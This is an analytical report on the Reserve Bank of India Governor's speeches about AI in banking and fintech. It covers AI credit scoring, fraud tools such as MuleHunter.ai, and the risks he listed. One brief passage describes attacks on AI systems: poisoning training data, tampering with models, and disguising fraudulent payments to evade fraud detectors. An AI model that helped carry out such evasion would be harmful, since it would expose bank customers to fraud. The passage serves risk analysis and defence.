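# Sanjay Malhotra's speeches on AI, innovation and risk in Indian finance

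## Who is Sanjay Malhotra, and when has he spoken about AI?

Sanjay Malhotra is the Governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), India's central bank. A career civil servant, he took office in December 2024 after working in the Revenue Department, which handles taxes within the finance ministry. He spent eleven months studying at Princeton University in 2008–09. Malhotra (2026), in *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating global challenges*, joked that nobody would have guessed how useful Alan Blinder's lessons there on monetary policy would prove. As Governor, he has spoken about artificial intelligence to bankers, fintech firms (technology companies that offer financial services, often in partnership with a bank) and other central banks. His words matter to them because the RBI writes rules that Indian lenders must follow, and several of his speeches refer to AI rules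 then in draft.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) regulates and supervises banks, payment systems and non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which are lenders without a bank licence. It also acts as lender of last resort and insures deposits. Malhotra listed these roles in an October 2026 address, which appears in *Speeches from RBI*. In a November 2025 lecture at the Delhi School of Economics, he sorted the RBI's regulation by purpose: capital and liquidity rules that keep firms sound, conduct rules that protect customers, help for law enforcement, and social aims such as lending to priority sectors. An AI system that decides who gets a loan falls under at least the first two categories.

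Insurance and the securities markets have their own regulators. When reporters asked Malhotra in October 2026 about a proposed cut in the commissions that banks earn on insurance, he said the decision belonged to the insurance regulator. Many fintech firms also sit outside the RBI's prudential rules. Malhotra (2026) said in *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance* that this was right because heavy regulation would burden young companies. The RBI reaches such firms mostly through the lenders they work with. Deputy Governor Swaminathan J explained in an October 2026 speech, published by the Reserve Bank of India, that a fintech firm may find the borrower and an outside company's model may support the lending decision, but the licensed lender stays responsible. The RBI also recognises self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that set baseline standards, and Malhotra announced the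 second one for fintech in September 2026.

### The public systems his speeches assume

Malhotra assumes in nearly everything he says about AI that India's digital public infrastructure is in place. This infrastructure consists of shared public systems for identity, payments and data, on which private firms build services. Malhotra (2025) described it as three layers in *Driving inclusive and sustainable growth through digital public infrastructure and FinTech*.

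The identity layer is Aadhaar, the national identity system, which has more than 1.4 billion enrolments. Banks can use it to verify new customers electronically and immediately, and the government uses it to pay benefits directly. The payments layer includes the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts. In October 2025 Malhotra said UPI had close to 490 million users and handled nearly 20 billion transactions a month, almost half of the world's real-time payments by volume. Eleven months later he said it handled about 24 billion a month.

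The data layer matters most for AI, and his account of it reflects his old job. He pointed out that the tax authorities now process an income tax return in ten days on average, and that many taxpayers get a refund within 24 hours, because almost all income data is digital. Sales tax records are digital too. DigiLocker, a service for storing and sharing official documents, had over 590 million users. Lenders need records like these if they want a model to assess borrowers with no credit history, and two further systems exist to deliver them.

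One is the Account Aggregator framework. An account aggregator is a licensed intermediary that, with a person's consent, passes their financial data from the institution that holds it to the institution that wants it. Malhotra told fintech firms in 2026 that the design prevents the aggregator from seeing or exploiting the data. His October 2025 figures were 17 aggregators, 150 institutions supplying data, 650 using it, 160 million accounts and 3.66 billion data requests. Institutions using data outnumbered those supplying it by more than four to one, which fits his remark that the framework's success depended on bringing in more financial information. He said it also depended on the aggregators working with one another. At a press conference on 7 October 2026, he described a step in that direction, which will let a person see deposits at all participating banks through any single aggregator.

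The other system is the Unified Lending Interface (ULI), which gives lenders consent-based access to many data sources at once. Its pilot began in August 2023. By 3 October 2025 it connected 58 lenders to 120 data sources and services, and those lenders had sanctioned 3.2 million loans worth ₹1.75 trillion. Malhotra presented it as a way to close India's credit gap and said lenders were already using its data to build alternative credit models for first-time borrowers. His totals give an average loan of about ₹550,000. That is nearly twice the ₹300,000 annual household income limit for microfinance, so most of the money lent through ULI probably did not go to the very poor. He gave no breakdown, though, and many of the loans could still have been small.

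### The dated record

The occasions below run from October 2025 to November 2026. The last column counts paragraphs that name AI where a full text allows it.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Form of the record | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2025 | Global Fintech Fest, Mumbai | Fintech firms and financiers | Full prepared text | One of five areas, in two short paragraphs |
| 14 Jul 2026 | Half-yearly meeting, Mumbai | Heads of public-sector and some private banks | Press summary | One point in the opening remarks |
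| 11 Aug 2026 | FIBAC, Mumbai | Bankers | Full prepared text | The whole theme |
| 8 Sep 2026 | Global Fintech Fest, opening session | The Prime Minister, fintech founders, the press | Official text and press report | One mention in the press report |
| 10 Sep 2026 | Global Fintech Fest, keynote | Fintech firms | Full prepared text | 6 of 35 paragraphs |
| 3 Oct 2026 | Kautilya Economic Conclave | An international audience | Full prepared text | 5 of 41 paragraphs |
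| 7 Oct 2026 | Press conference on interest rates | Reporters | Edited transcript | Two questions |
| 19 Oct 2026 | Samvad 2026, New Delhi | Central banks | Press report | On the seminar's agenda |
| 25 Oct 2026 (published) | Opening of an RBI data centre, Bhubaneswar | The Prime Minister and other ministers | Full text, in Hindi | 3 of 11 paragraphs, in passing |
| 23 Nov 2026 | Meeting with NBFC chiefs, Mumbai | Heads of NBFCs | Press summary of an RBI statement | None reported |

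Malhotra's prepared texts are the most reliable source, but they record what he planned to say, and news reports sometimes differ from them. Kanchwala (2025), in *'Let India Lead How The Future Of Digital Finance Shapes Globally'*, quotes his final point that October as "Think global by working local", where the published text has "think global, anchor local". That difference is minor, but one from 10 September 2026 matters more. News On AIR's *Connectivity and trust important for digital finance to grow* (2026), a bulletin from India's public broadcaster, jointly credits Malhotra and the chairman of the securities regulator SEBI with stressing the responsible use of "Agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. The phrase is absent from Malhotra's prepared text. It does appear in the festival's official theme, which Entrepreneur India's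 *PM Modi Inaugurates Global Fintech Fest 2026* (2026) gives in full and which Malhotra quoted without those words. The broadcaster may have taken the phrase from the theme or from the SEBI chairman, or Malhotra may have departed from his script. This evidence is too weak to credit him with a view on AI agents.

### October 2025: AI as public infrastructure

The first keynote in the table was mainly about public infrastructure, with AI as one item. Malhotra told the fintech industry that India's first digital phase had built foundations and widened access to savings, insurance and investments. He said the next phase would deepen that access by "using data responsibly", and he named five areas for it.

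The first area was the pooling of financial data through account aggregators and ULI. The second was the digital rupee, the RBI's digital currency, whose retail pilot had 19 banks and 7 million users. He liked that the government can program it. In Gujarat, for example, farmers on one scheme can spend a subsidy only on approved farm inputs inside a set area. The third was tokenisation, which means issuing financial assets as digital tokens. He announced a new platform for this, the Unified Markets Interface. The fourth area was AI, and the fifth was digital fraud.

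He made two proposals about AI. The first was to build it into existing public systems to make them easier to use. His example was payment by conversation, where a person who struggles with a phone's menus could say whom to pay. Malhotra thought this could bring millions into the formal economy. The second was that AI could itself become a public good, as Aadhaar and UPI had. Drawing on a report published that August by the FREE-AI Committee, an RBI committee on responsible and ethical AI, he named three things India should build in common: a standardised data infrastructure for the financial sector, computing resources, and Indian AI models made for the needs of finance. The reasoning for this second proposal can be inferred from the rest of the speech. Small firms had been able to start quickly because they did not have to build identity checks or payment rails themselves, and shared data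 and computing might do the same for firms that cannot afford their own. He did not say who would pay for any of it or run it.

He closed with five thoughts for the industry:

- Build for inclusion, giving priority to people whom finance does not yet reach, even where wealthier customers bring higher profits.
- Put the customer first, with products that older people, disabled people and those with little digital experience can use. Ideally, he said, a service should be so well designed that nobody needs customer service.
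- Innovate in credit, so that small businesses and individuals gain from digital lending as they have from digital payments.
- Give priority to trust and compliance, with data protection, transparency and consumer safeguards in every product.
- Think globally while staying anchored locally, by learning from partners abroad and strengthening India's part in the future of digital finance.

In this speech, Malhotra did not discuss how AI might go wrong, such as through bias, unexplained decisions or dependence on a few suppliers. His fourth closing thought came closest, but it applied to every fintech product, not AI in particular. In the passage on fraud, he treated crime as a by-product of digital finance in general. He used the FREE-AI report only as a list of things to build. In a speech ten months later, he cited the same report on the tension between AI's promise and its dangers, and gave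 a detailed list of risks.

### July to November 2026: from one item to a theme

AI was still not Malhotra's main subject in spring 2026. The Reserve Bank of India's *Speeches* index lists three items by him between late February and mid-May, on India's growth, financial markets and monetary policy. Swaminathan gave the lecture with AI in its title in April.

*RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (Mirza, 2026) reports that in July Malhotra opened the half-yearly meeting with bank chiefs by encouraging them to use advanced technologies, including AI, to reach more customers, cut costs and improve service. He also called for strong cybersecurity, internal controls, and safeguards against fraud and the misuse of customer data. The article summarizes a private meeting, so his exact words and emphasis are uncertain.

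Malhotra gave his main speech on AI four weeks later at FIBAC, the annual banking conference of the industry body FICCI and the Indian Banks' Association, which had AI as its theme. In *Winning in the AI Era*, Malhotra (2026) told the bankers that AI would define their decade as liberalisation had defined the 1990s. He gave five reasons to adopt it, listed seven risks and set out what he expected of every institution. At the same conference a year earlier, his priorities had been financial stability, ease of doing business, and more and cheaper bank credit. He has since referred back to the 2026 speech, summarising its reasons and risks for the fintech industry on 10 September and citing it in a footnote to the Kautilya address.

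Malhotra's two September appearances at the Global Fintech Fest differed a good deal. The Reserve Bank of India's *Welcome Remarks by RBI Governor in the Inaugural Session* (2026) open with a greeting to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and the occasion was celebratory. In the account by Outlook Business (2026), AI comes up once, as a tool that has strengthened fraud detection. In the keynote two days later, AI was one topic in a speech about trust, inclusion and the export of Indian systems, but he listed its risks as opacity, bias, herding, cyber risk, privacy and the loss of human judgement. He told fintech firms that they had to reduce these risks to keep consumers' trust. Eleven months earlier, in October 2025, he had given no such warning at the same festival to much of the same audience, so the choice of venue cannot be the whole reason for the change.

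At the Kautilya Economic Conclave on 3 October, Malhotra spoke about financial stability and described AI as a source of danger to the world's financial system, through inflated share prices and cyberattacks. IANS's *India well placed amid global AI risks, strong fundamentals offer resilience* (2026) led with the share prices, and a reporter from the agency raised them again at the press conference four days later. Malhotra answered that he had been speaking to a global audience about global risks. When another reporter asked which AI risk worried him most, he said all of them were material, but cyber risk was the most significant for central bankers. This short, unscripted reply deserves less weight than a prepared text, though he had given cyber risk the same priority at the conclave.

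Malhotra's remaining appearances that autumn add little on AI. IANS's *RBI's 'Samvad 2026' kicks off, focuses on monetary policy* (2026) reports that he gave the welcome address at an international seminar for central banks, but the RBI's speech feed doesn't include the text. In a Hindi speech in Bhubaneswar, he said that the RBI was encouraging AI based on accountability, fairness and explainability, and that a new training institute would teach AI skills to RBI and bank staff. He also reminded Prime Minister Modi that in April 2024, eight months before Malhotra became Governor, Modi had urged the RBI to take up AI.

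On 23 November he met the heads of NBFCs. Business Standard's *RBI Governor urges NBFCs to strengthen cyber defences, responsible lending* (2026), citing an RBI statement, reports that the meeting covered sustainable lending, fair debt recovery and cybersecurity, and that he asked boards and senior managers to oversee cyber and technology risks themselves. Its account of the meeting does not mention AI. A week earlier, after a rise in cyberattacks on financial institutions, the RBI had sent banks and NBFCs an advisory on securing the software interfaces their systems use to transfer funds.

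## Why does he want banks and fintech firms to use AI?

At FIBAC in August 2026, Malhotra told bankers that the RBI saw AI as "a capability to be responsibly harnessed", and not only as a risk to contain. He gave five reasons for adopting it: cheaper credit decisions, better service, wider inclusion, lower operating costs and stronger defences against fraud. He said the list was not a mandate and that each bank's plan should reflect its customers, risk appetite and ability to govern what it deploys. But he also urged every bank to ask how it could adopt AI faster, and he wanted boards to drive the effort with sustained investment instead of disconnected projects.

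### Credit for people without a credit history

Lenders normally judge applicants by their past loans and formal accounts. A gig worker or small shop may have neither, so the lender has to investigate by hand or refuse. Malhotra wants AI models to use alternative data: cash flows, sales tax filings, utility payments and "digital footprints", the traces people leave when they use phones and websites.

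A lender builds such a model from earlier loans whose outcomes it knows. The model finds patterns associated with repayment, such as steady monthly takings or punctual electricity payments, and uses them to estimate a new applicant's probability of default. The lender approves applicants whose probability is below a cut-off. Account aggregators and ULI can supply the data, so each additional assessment takes very little staff time. Malhotra's argument depends on the resulting fall in the cost of each additional loan.

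Suppose a lender spends ₹1,000 to assess an applicant manually. That is 0.1% of a ₹1 million loan but 5% of a ₹20,000 loan. If the borrower repays the smaller loan in equal instalments over a year, the average balance is a little over half the principal, so the lender needs about nine percentage points of annual interest to recover the cost of the assessment. An automated assessment at ₹50 would cost 0.25% of the same loan, or about half a percentage point of interest. The gap grows because the lender also pays to assess applicants it rejects. If it approves one applicant in four, it spends ₹4,000 on manual assessments for every loan it makes, compared with ₹200 on automated ones.

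This leaves out much of what decides whether a small loan makes money. The lender also has to pay for funds, collect instalments and absorb defaults, and a cheaper assessment may be less accurate. If every applicant is approved, automation saves ₹950 per loan, but a borrower who repays nothing costs the lender ₹20,000. About five extra defaults of that kind per hundred loans would wipe out the saving. Cheaper assessment doesn't by itself reduce collection costs, and building and maintaining the model also costs money.

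Malhotra gave no repayment figures for loans based on alternative data, so this part of his case is plausible but not backed by results. *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2026), a chapter of the Reserve Bank of India's annual report, reports that ULI had 117 lenders and 134 data services at the end of March 2026, with the number of lenders roughly doubling in six months. That is good evidence of adoption, but it doesn't show how many borrowers were new to credit, how many of those an ordinary assessment would have refused, or how they repaid. Repayment is hard to judge even with a lender's own records, because the lender sees outcomes only for people it approved. It could learn more by approving a small random sample of applicants whom the model would reject, though this would add some losses.

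Some people also have little alternative data. The Reserve Bank of India's *Payment and Settlement Systems and Information Technology* (2026), another chapter of the annual report, reports a survey of more than 30,000 people, 52% of whom had adopted digital payments. Adoption varied with age, income, gender and location. A model has little data on someone who deals only in cash, so the method should help most with people who are already active online but have never borrowed.

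Malhotra also suggested using AI to monitor loans that banks have already made. Models for credit risk, cash needs and stress scenarios could help banks and the RBI spot problems before they appear in financial statements.

### Service and inclusion

Malhotra's example for customer service was a relationship manager, the bank employee who looks after a set of customers. An AI system would suggest a suitable product or warn of a risk, and the manager could serve more people. He also mentioned complaint handling and personalised financial guidance. His condition was that AI should support human judgement and not merely replace it. A bank could use the same system to push whatever product earns it the most. The RBI was already working on that problem, without reference to AI, and issued draft rules against the mis-selling of financial products in February 2026.

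Malhotra described inclusion as perhaps the most important reason for a country of India's size and diversity to use AI. In October 2025 he had suggested payment by conversation, and at FIBAC he extended the idea to banking through voice services in Indian languages. A customer who cannot read the language of an app could speak to it. His other example was early warning of default. A model might detect that a borrower's income has become irregular or that the account balance keeps falling, and the bank could offer advice or new terms before the borrower misses a payment. Malhotra wanted banks to counsel such borrowers, not only recover money from them, but a lender could also use the same prediction to cut a credit line or start collection sooner.

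If AI makes poorer customers profitable, fintech firms should be competing for them. In September 2026 Malhotra complained that too much of the industry's effort still went to people who already had bank accounts, were comfortable with digital services and appeared in credit bureau records. He wanted more attention to small farmers, women entrepreneurs, informal workers and smaller towns. He called the industry's preference understandable because costs and benefits justified it, though he had just said that modern credit assessment made the harder work of serving other customers commercially viable.

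The two statements are compatible. A small loan to a farmer can be profitable and still earn less than a larger loan to a salaried customer, and AI lowers the cost of assessing both. But this weakens the inclusion argument, because firms may use cheaper assessment to serve their existing market at a better margin. Malhotra responded in that passage with an appeal to keep the last person in the queue at the centre of innovation, but he proposed nothing there that would change what firms earn from doing so.

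### Operating costs

His fourth reason was efficiency. The prepared text has no figure, but Outlook Business (2026) quotes him as saying at the conference that banks' operating costs were 47 to 49% of their income. He thought AI could lower these costs across operations, sales, customer service, lending and collections. His examples were mostly clerical: processing documents, reconciling accounts, choosing samples for internal audit, reporting transactions and preparing returns for the regulator. Automation would reduce manual errors and free skilled staff for work that needs judgement.

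This is probably the least speculative of the five reasons, since a bank can measure how long a task takes before and after it adopts AI. The size of the gain is less clear. Malhotra named no target, and the spending he asked for on computing, staff and training comes before any saving. Borrowers benefit from lower costs only if banks pass them on.

### How a learning fraud model differs from fixed rules

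Malhotra's fifth reason was that banks need AI to fight AI-enabled fraud. Criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice, for example, or to write convincing messages in many languages. He argued that rule-based filters lag behind criminals who keep adapting, and that only machine-learning models can detect unusual payments in real time.

A fixed-rule filter applies conditions that staff have written, such as stopping any transfer above ₹50,000 to a new recipient after midnight. A criminal who discovers this rule can send ₹49,000 or wait until morning, and the filter will miss every such payment until somebody rewrites it. A learning model is trained on past payments, including known frauds, to find which combinations of amount, time, device, recipient and account behaviour tend to go with fraud. It scores each payment for fraud risk, so a transfer of ₹49,000 scores almost as high as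 one of ₹51,000. When the bank confirms new frauds, it can retrain the model on them.

Fixed rules also run in real time, so the model's advantage is that it can weigh many weak signals together and adapt to new ones. Adapting can be slow, because victims may report a fraud days later, and until they do, the model has no confirmed example of a new method to learn from. Some models look for anything unusual without needing confirmed cases, but they can also flag honest customers who do unusual things. A bank can sensibly use rules for known types of fraud and a model for the rest.

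### MuleHunter.ai

The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, an RBI subsidiary, has built a system of this kind to detect mule accounts. Thieves usually pass stolen money through these accounts instead of sending it straight to their own. The holders may have lent out their accounts for a commission, or may not know what is happening. According to the hub's project page, *MuleHunter.ai*, banks' fixed rules produced many false alarms, worked slowly and missed many mule accounts.

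MuleHunter.ai analyses an account's behaviour and transactions, compares them with patterns from real frauds, and estimates the probability that the account is a mule. It uses lessons from across the banking system, so a bank can benefit from what was learned from frauds elsewhere. The bank then does its own checks and decides what to do. Malhotra said in October 2025 that the tool had spread from about 5 banks to 21 since the start of that year. The RBI counted 26 at the end of March 2026, and the finance ministry told Parliament on 28 July that the number was 29 (TaxGuru, *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds*, 2026).

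There is much less evidence on performance. EaseMoney, citing the Free Press Journal, reports that Malhotra said at the Delhi School of Economics that banks were detecting 20,000 mule accounts a month. In the same report, he is described as close to a target of 20 banks, although he had announced 21 a month earlier, so the figures need some caution. Moneycontrol (2025) quotes an RBI official who put the tool's accuracy at Canara Bank, a large public-sector lender, at 95%.

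That percentage means little without the number of false alarms. If a bank had a million accounts, 1,000 of them mules, a tool that classified 95% of each group correctly would catch 950 mules but also flag 49,950 innocent customers. Fewer than one in fifty flagged accounts would be a mule. If the official instead meant that 95% of flagged accounts turned out to be mules, the tool is very good.

False alarms matter because a bank may freeze a customer's money. On 27 November 2026 the RBI finalised rules for temporary holds on suspected mule money, which take effect in July 2027. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) describes the procedure in the September draft, which the RBI modified before finalising. Monitoring systems, including AI tools, could flag a transaction of ₹1,000 or more. The bank would tell the customer at once, allow 20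 days for an explanation and decide within 10 days of receiving one. A hold could last at most 60 days unless the police or another authority directed otherwise. Banks could freeze a whole account only as a last resort.

### The Digital Payments Intelligence Platform

Unlike MuleHunter.ai, which scores accounts, the Digital Payments Intelligence Platform (DPIP) will score individual payments, using information from many banks about both sender and recipient. Its first phase is a shared registry of people and accounts that banks have linked to suspected fraud. A bank can check the registry before it opens an account. The registry has been running since August 2025, and the RBI counted seven banks in the pilot at the end of March 2026. The second phase, which the RBI expects to complete in 2026–27, adds the AI model. Malhotra was still calling the platform "proposed" in September 2026.

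Saha (2026), in *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI*, interviewed K Satyanarayana Raju, who heads the company set up to run the platform. Raju said a bank would see whether the payer and recipient were low, medium or high risk. It could let a low-risk payment through immediately, delay a medium-risk one and investigate a high-risk one, perhaps by asking the recipient for documents. Each bank would set its own tolerance. Raju also said cyber fraud would be hard to control unless banks stopped opening mule accounts, and the registry can help with that even before the AI model is ready.

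### Safeguards that do not depend on AI

At FIBAC, Malhotra went a little beyond his prepared text and said, "It is AI and AI alone that can help limit AI frauds." This seems too strong, given the RBI's own measures. In October 2025 he had listed two-factor authentication, controls that let customers switch off transactions, special internet domains for banks and reserved number series for their calls. A customer who knows that a real bank's website ends in ".bank.in" has some protection against a fake one, even if AI wrote a convincing message linking to it.

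Two-factor authentication offers less protection when criminals persuade customers to make the payment themselves, because the real customer passes every identity check. The RBI described such fraud in its annual report as a continuing challenge despite existing safeguards. An AI model may also miss it, though a suspicious recipient account could reveal it.

In November 2026 the RBI proposed another approach, described in Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). Customers could cap the amount per payment, per recipient and per day, and disable a payment channel altogether or during chosen hours. A trusted person could provide an extra check on high-value transfers. A "Stop Switch" would immediately block new outward payments, but existing standing instructions and the bank's own recoveries would continue. A cap limits the loss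 even if nobody recognises the fraud, whether or not the criminal used AI.

Official fraud totals don't show how much AI has helped. Kashmir Life's *Digital Payment Frauds Touch Rs 4,457 Cr In 11 Years, Govt Says* reports a fall from 293,239 cases in 2023–24 to 5,997 in 2025–26, but the RBI changed the reporting rules in July 2024. Kashmir Life's *Cyber Fraud Losses Hit Rs 13002 Crore* gives a different government count of nearly 8 million cases over three years, worth ₹130 billion. Neither count separates out fraud committed with AI. Most bank fraud by value also involves loans, where a filter on payments would be of little use. Outlook Business' *Bank frauds down 57% to 10,114 cases* attributes ₹408 billion of the ₹480 billion that banks and financial institutions reported in 2025–26 to loans.

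Malhotra's claim is more convincing as an argument for including AI among the defences. UPI alone handles about 9,000 payments a second on average, far too many for people to review. The proposed caps and the Stop Switch also protect only customers who use them, while a bank's detection model can cover people who have never opened their payment settings. In April 2026 the RBI suggested a one-hour delay on certain high-value transfers, which would not have required customers to plan ahead, but it left the delay out of the November draft.

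## Which risks does he warn of, and how would each arise?

After making the case for AI at FIBAC, Malhotra listed seven risks: opacity, bias, concentration and herding, dependence on vendors, misuse of data, attacks on AI systems, and the erosion of human judgement. He gave an example for some and only a sentence or two of explanation for others, and he gave no figures for any.

### Opaque decisions

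A traditional credit scorecard adds points for a steady income and subtracts them for late payments, so anyone can see why an applicant scored too low. A deep-learning model passes its inputs through many layers of calculation, using millions of numerical settings adjusted in training, and no single setting corresponds to a reason. Malhotra gave the example of an AI system that recommends refusing credit to a small business. He said the borrower and the regulator were both entitled to know why.

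The borrower needs a reason for the decision to be able to act on it. If the model has matched the business with another company's tax filings, an explanation could expose the mistake. Auditors, boards and the RBI need to know that the model is doing what its designers intended. A model can score well in tests because of a quirk in one year's data and then fail when conditions change.

Analysts can probe such a model by changing one input at a time and watching the score. This only partly explains the model, because inputs like turnover and tax paid move together in real life, so the altered case may describe a business that could not exist. Deputy Governor T Rabi Sankar (2025) pointed out in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that regulatory actions and refusals of service normally require reasons, so firms may be unable to use unexplainable models for them.

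### Bias and exclusion

Malhotra warned that a model trained on past lending may learn old prejudices against certain places, occupations or communities. If past loan officers turned away most applicants from one district, whatever their means, a model trained to imitate them will copy the refusals. A model trained on repayment instead will have few loans from the district to learn from, so its estimates there will be unreliable. Deleting the district from the data may not help, because a person's language, phone or suppliers can reveal it. A model can therefore look neutral and still discriminate, which is why Malhotra called fairness a design requirement and "not a compliance checkbox".

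He offered no evidence that Indian lenders' models were already biased. The Reserve Bank of India's *Macrofinancial Risks* (2026), a chapter of its June financial stability report, reports a survey of ten large banks that together hold 89% of personal loans. Only about 2% of their new personal loans in the last quarter of 2025 went to first-time borrowers, who have no credit history. Yet these borrowers' one-year default rate was 0.35% in December 2025, the same as for borrowers overall, and it had been lower than the overall rate in each of the four preceding quarters.

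Economists sometimes use figures like these to look for unequal treatment. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, the members it accepts should repay better than average. First-time borrowers did repay slightly better for most of that year, so the banks may have been too cautious with them. But the banks may have picked only the safest, such as salaried people whose accounts they already held, and the next-safest applicant could be much riskier. The survey also doesn't separate AI decisions from human ones or break down the results by community. It is therefore only weak evidence of exclusion, probably of a kind that existed before AI.

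Approving more people is not enough on its own. According to the same chapter, fintech lenders' share of personal loans below ₹50,000 had reached 56.8% by March 2026, while their delinquencies had risen to 6.4%.

### Concentration and herding

The third risk Malhotra warned of was that a few foundation models (large general-purpose models that firms adapt to their own tasks) or vendors could come to support credit and trading decisions across much of the banking system. An error in a shared model would then affect many banks at once.

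Suppose a sound borrower applies to ten lenders, each of which wrongly refuses 5% of sound borrowers. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the borrower is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 5%.

| Among a million sound borrowers | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
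| Wrongful refusals in total | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| People refused at least once | About 401,000 | 50,000 |
| People refused by all ten | Effectively none | 50,000 |

Each lender makes the same number of mistakes whether the lenders use independent models or share one, so a regulator that inspected them one at a time would see no difference. With independent models, many people are unfairly refused but can borrow elsewhere. Fewer people are refused when the lenders share a model, but those people can't borrow from any of them.

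Bias can concentrate these wrongful refusals in one group. Suppose 100,000 of the million live in a district where the model is less accurate, and it wrongly refuses 41% of them but only 1% of everyone else. The overall error rate is still 5%, but 41,000 of the 50,000 people whom every lender refuses come from that tenth of the population.

The example assumes that everybody applies to all ten lenders, that the lenders sharing a model also feed it the same data and use the same cut-off, and that no employee overrides the model. If the cut-offs differ, only people refused by the most lenient lender are shut out completely. It is just as unrealistic to assume that the lenders' errors are fully independent, because ten models from ten vendors may learn from similar records and make similar mistakes. If a common cause leads every lender to refuse just 1% of sound borrowers, 10,000 people are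 shut out however varied the remaining errors are. Buying from different vendors therefore helps less than it seems to if the vendors all train their models on the same historical data.

In financial markets, similar trading models may all sell at once when a price falls, which pushes the price down further and sets off more selling. Malhotra said that models which are too similar could amplify volatility in this way, and that the RBI watches this risk "with particular care". He cited no case in which AI trading had done so.

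Firms with similar positions have rushed to sell before, without AI. Citing the International Monetary Fund, the Reserve Bank of India reports that hedge funds sold about $172 billion of US government bonds in early 2020 as they unwound similar trades, many of them made with borrowed money. Yields rose, and the Federal Reserve resumed large-scale bond purchases. AI could make such episodes faster or more common if it leads more firms to the same positions, while models that produce different recommendations would have the opposite effect.

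The Reserve Bank of India's *Regulatory Initiatives in the Financial Sector* (2026) notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has also pointed to the risk of concentration among AI providers. It adds that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, has a dedicated AI workstream for 2026.

### Dependence on vendors

A bank can also become locked in to a vendor, even one that no other bank uses. Malhotra expected most Indian banks, especially smaller ones, to buy AI from technology companies rather than build their own foundation models. He called this understandable, but told banks they could not conclude that "governance can stop at your own walls".

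The vendor may update its model, in which case the bank's earlier tests no longer apply to the version it is running. The vendor may also refuse to let the bank's auditors inspect the model, or go out of business. By then the bank may have built its lending process around the product and let go of the staff who could have done the work without it.

Indian financial institutions already depend heavily on outside suppliers for other technology. In the Reserve Bank of India's mid-2026 cyber survey of 33 banks and 10 large NBFCs, 93% depended partly or substantially on vendors for cybersecurity work, and three-quarters had moderate to very high dependence on outside providers for critical applications. These figures cover technology in general, but AI seems likely to add to this dependence.

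### Data privacy

Malhotra said that firms with AI systems may be tempted to feed them more data than they need, keep the data too long, or use it for purposes the customer never agreed to. For example, a customer might share bank statements to get a loan, and the lender might later use them to work out when that person is short of cash and likely to accept an expensive offer. Sankar had earlier raised a similar worry about using behavioural data for manipulative selling.

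Malhotra told bankers to treat India's data protection law as a minimum. A month later, he urged fintech firms to treat customer data as a fiduciary responsibility (a duty to act in the customer's interest), according to Deccan Chronicle's *Treat Data As Fiduciary Responsibility RBI Gov Tells Fintechs* (2026).

This risk counts against his argument for using alternative data to widen credit. A lender can't always know in advance which data will improve a model, so it has a reason to collect everything and find out. People without a credit history, who are the least able to refuse, would have to reveal the most about themselves to get a loan.

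### Attacks on AI systems, and attacks that use AI

Attackers can also target AI systems themselves. Malhotra mentioned attackers who corrupt the data a model learns from, tamper with the model, or disguise a fraudulent payment so that a fraud detector lets it through. The more a bank relies on AI for its defence, the more attackers gain by defeating the AI. A bank that gave up its fixed rules and human checks would have no other defence if the model failed.

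Much of the RBI's work on AI in 2026 concerned the separate danger that criminals could use AI to attack ordinary banking software. In April the American AI company Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and withheld it from public release because it could be misused. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* reports that India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, chaired a meeting about the threat with senior bankers and officials.

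The RBI sent an advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats to commercial banks on 27 April and another to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. According to KPMG's summary, *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), the advisories call for faster repair of known flaws, an up-to-date inventory of systems, and designs that assume an intruder may already be inside. Faster repair matters because AI helps attackers work out sooner how to exploit a flaw, and a bank is exposed from then until it fixes the flaw. The advisories also cover more convincing impersonation of staff and customers.

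At a press conference on 5 June, Deputy Governor Swaminathan J said of Mythos that the RBI had issued the required advisories and remained "fully prepared" (Asia Insurance Post, *RBI says fully prepared for 'Mythos' cyber threat*, 2026). Mythos could also help defenders find their own flaws before attackers do. The Free Press Journal's *RBI says it is prepared for cybersecurity threats from Mythos AI* reports that selected organisations in more than 15 additional countries, including India, were to get access, but Swaminathan was still waiting for the details.

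The results of the cyber survey, published at the end of that month, were more mixed. Institutions ranked AI-enabled threats as their leading cyber risk for the next 12 months, ahead of dependence on third parties. Most rated their preparedness for these threats as "developing" or "intermediate", and a smaller share called it "mature". At the same time, 98% rated their current cyber risk as moderate or lower, and nearly a third said it had grown over the year. The Reserve Bank of India also found that 81% spent less than 5% of revenue on IT, though it cautioned that this percentage of revenue varies with a firm's business model. Firms were describing themselves to their own regulator, so their answers may well be flattering, which makes it more significant that so few called their preparedness "mature".

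At FIBAC, an industry leader asked Malhotra to name the biggest medium-term risks to India's financial system. Deccan Chronicle's *Geopolitical, Trade Uncertainties, Cyber Risks Major Risks To Financial System* (2026) reports that he named cyber risk along with public debt in rich countries, high share prices, geopolitics and trade. He added that Indian banks were very well positioned, with capital at 17–18% of risk-weighted assets and bad loans below 2% of lending. Those figures are good reasons for confidence about loan losses, but they are little evidence of how well banks would withstand a cyberattack, because capital can pay for the damage but can't restart a payment system or recover stolen data.

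### The erosion of human judgement and accountability

Malhotra called the loss of human judgement perhaps the most important risk. He said that "the model decided" could never be an acceptable answer to a customer, an auditor or the RBI. People at the bank must be able to explain a decision, intervene in it and, where necessary, override it.

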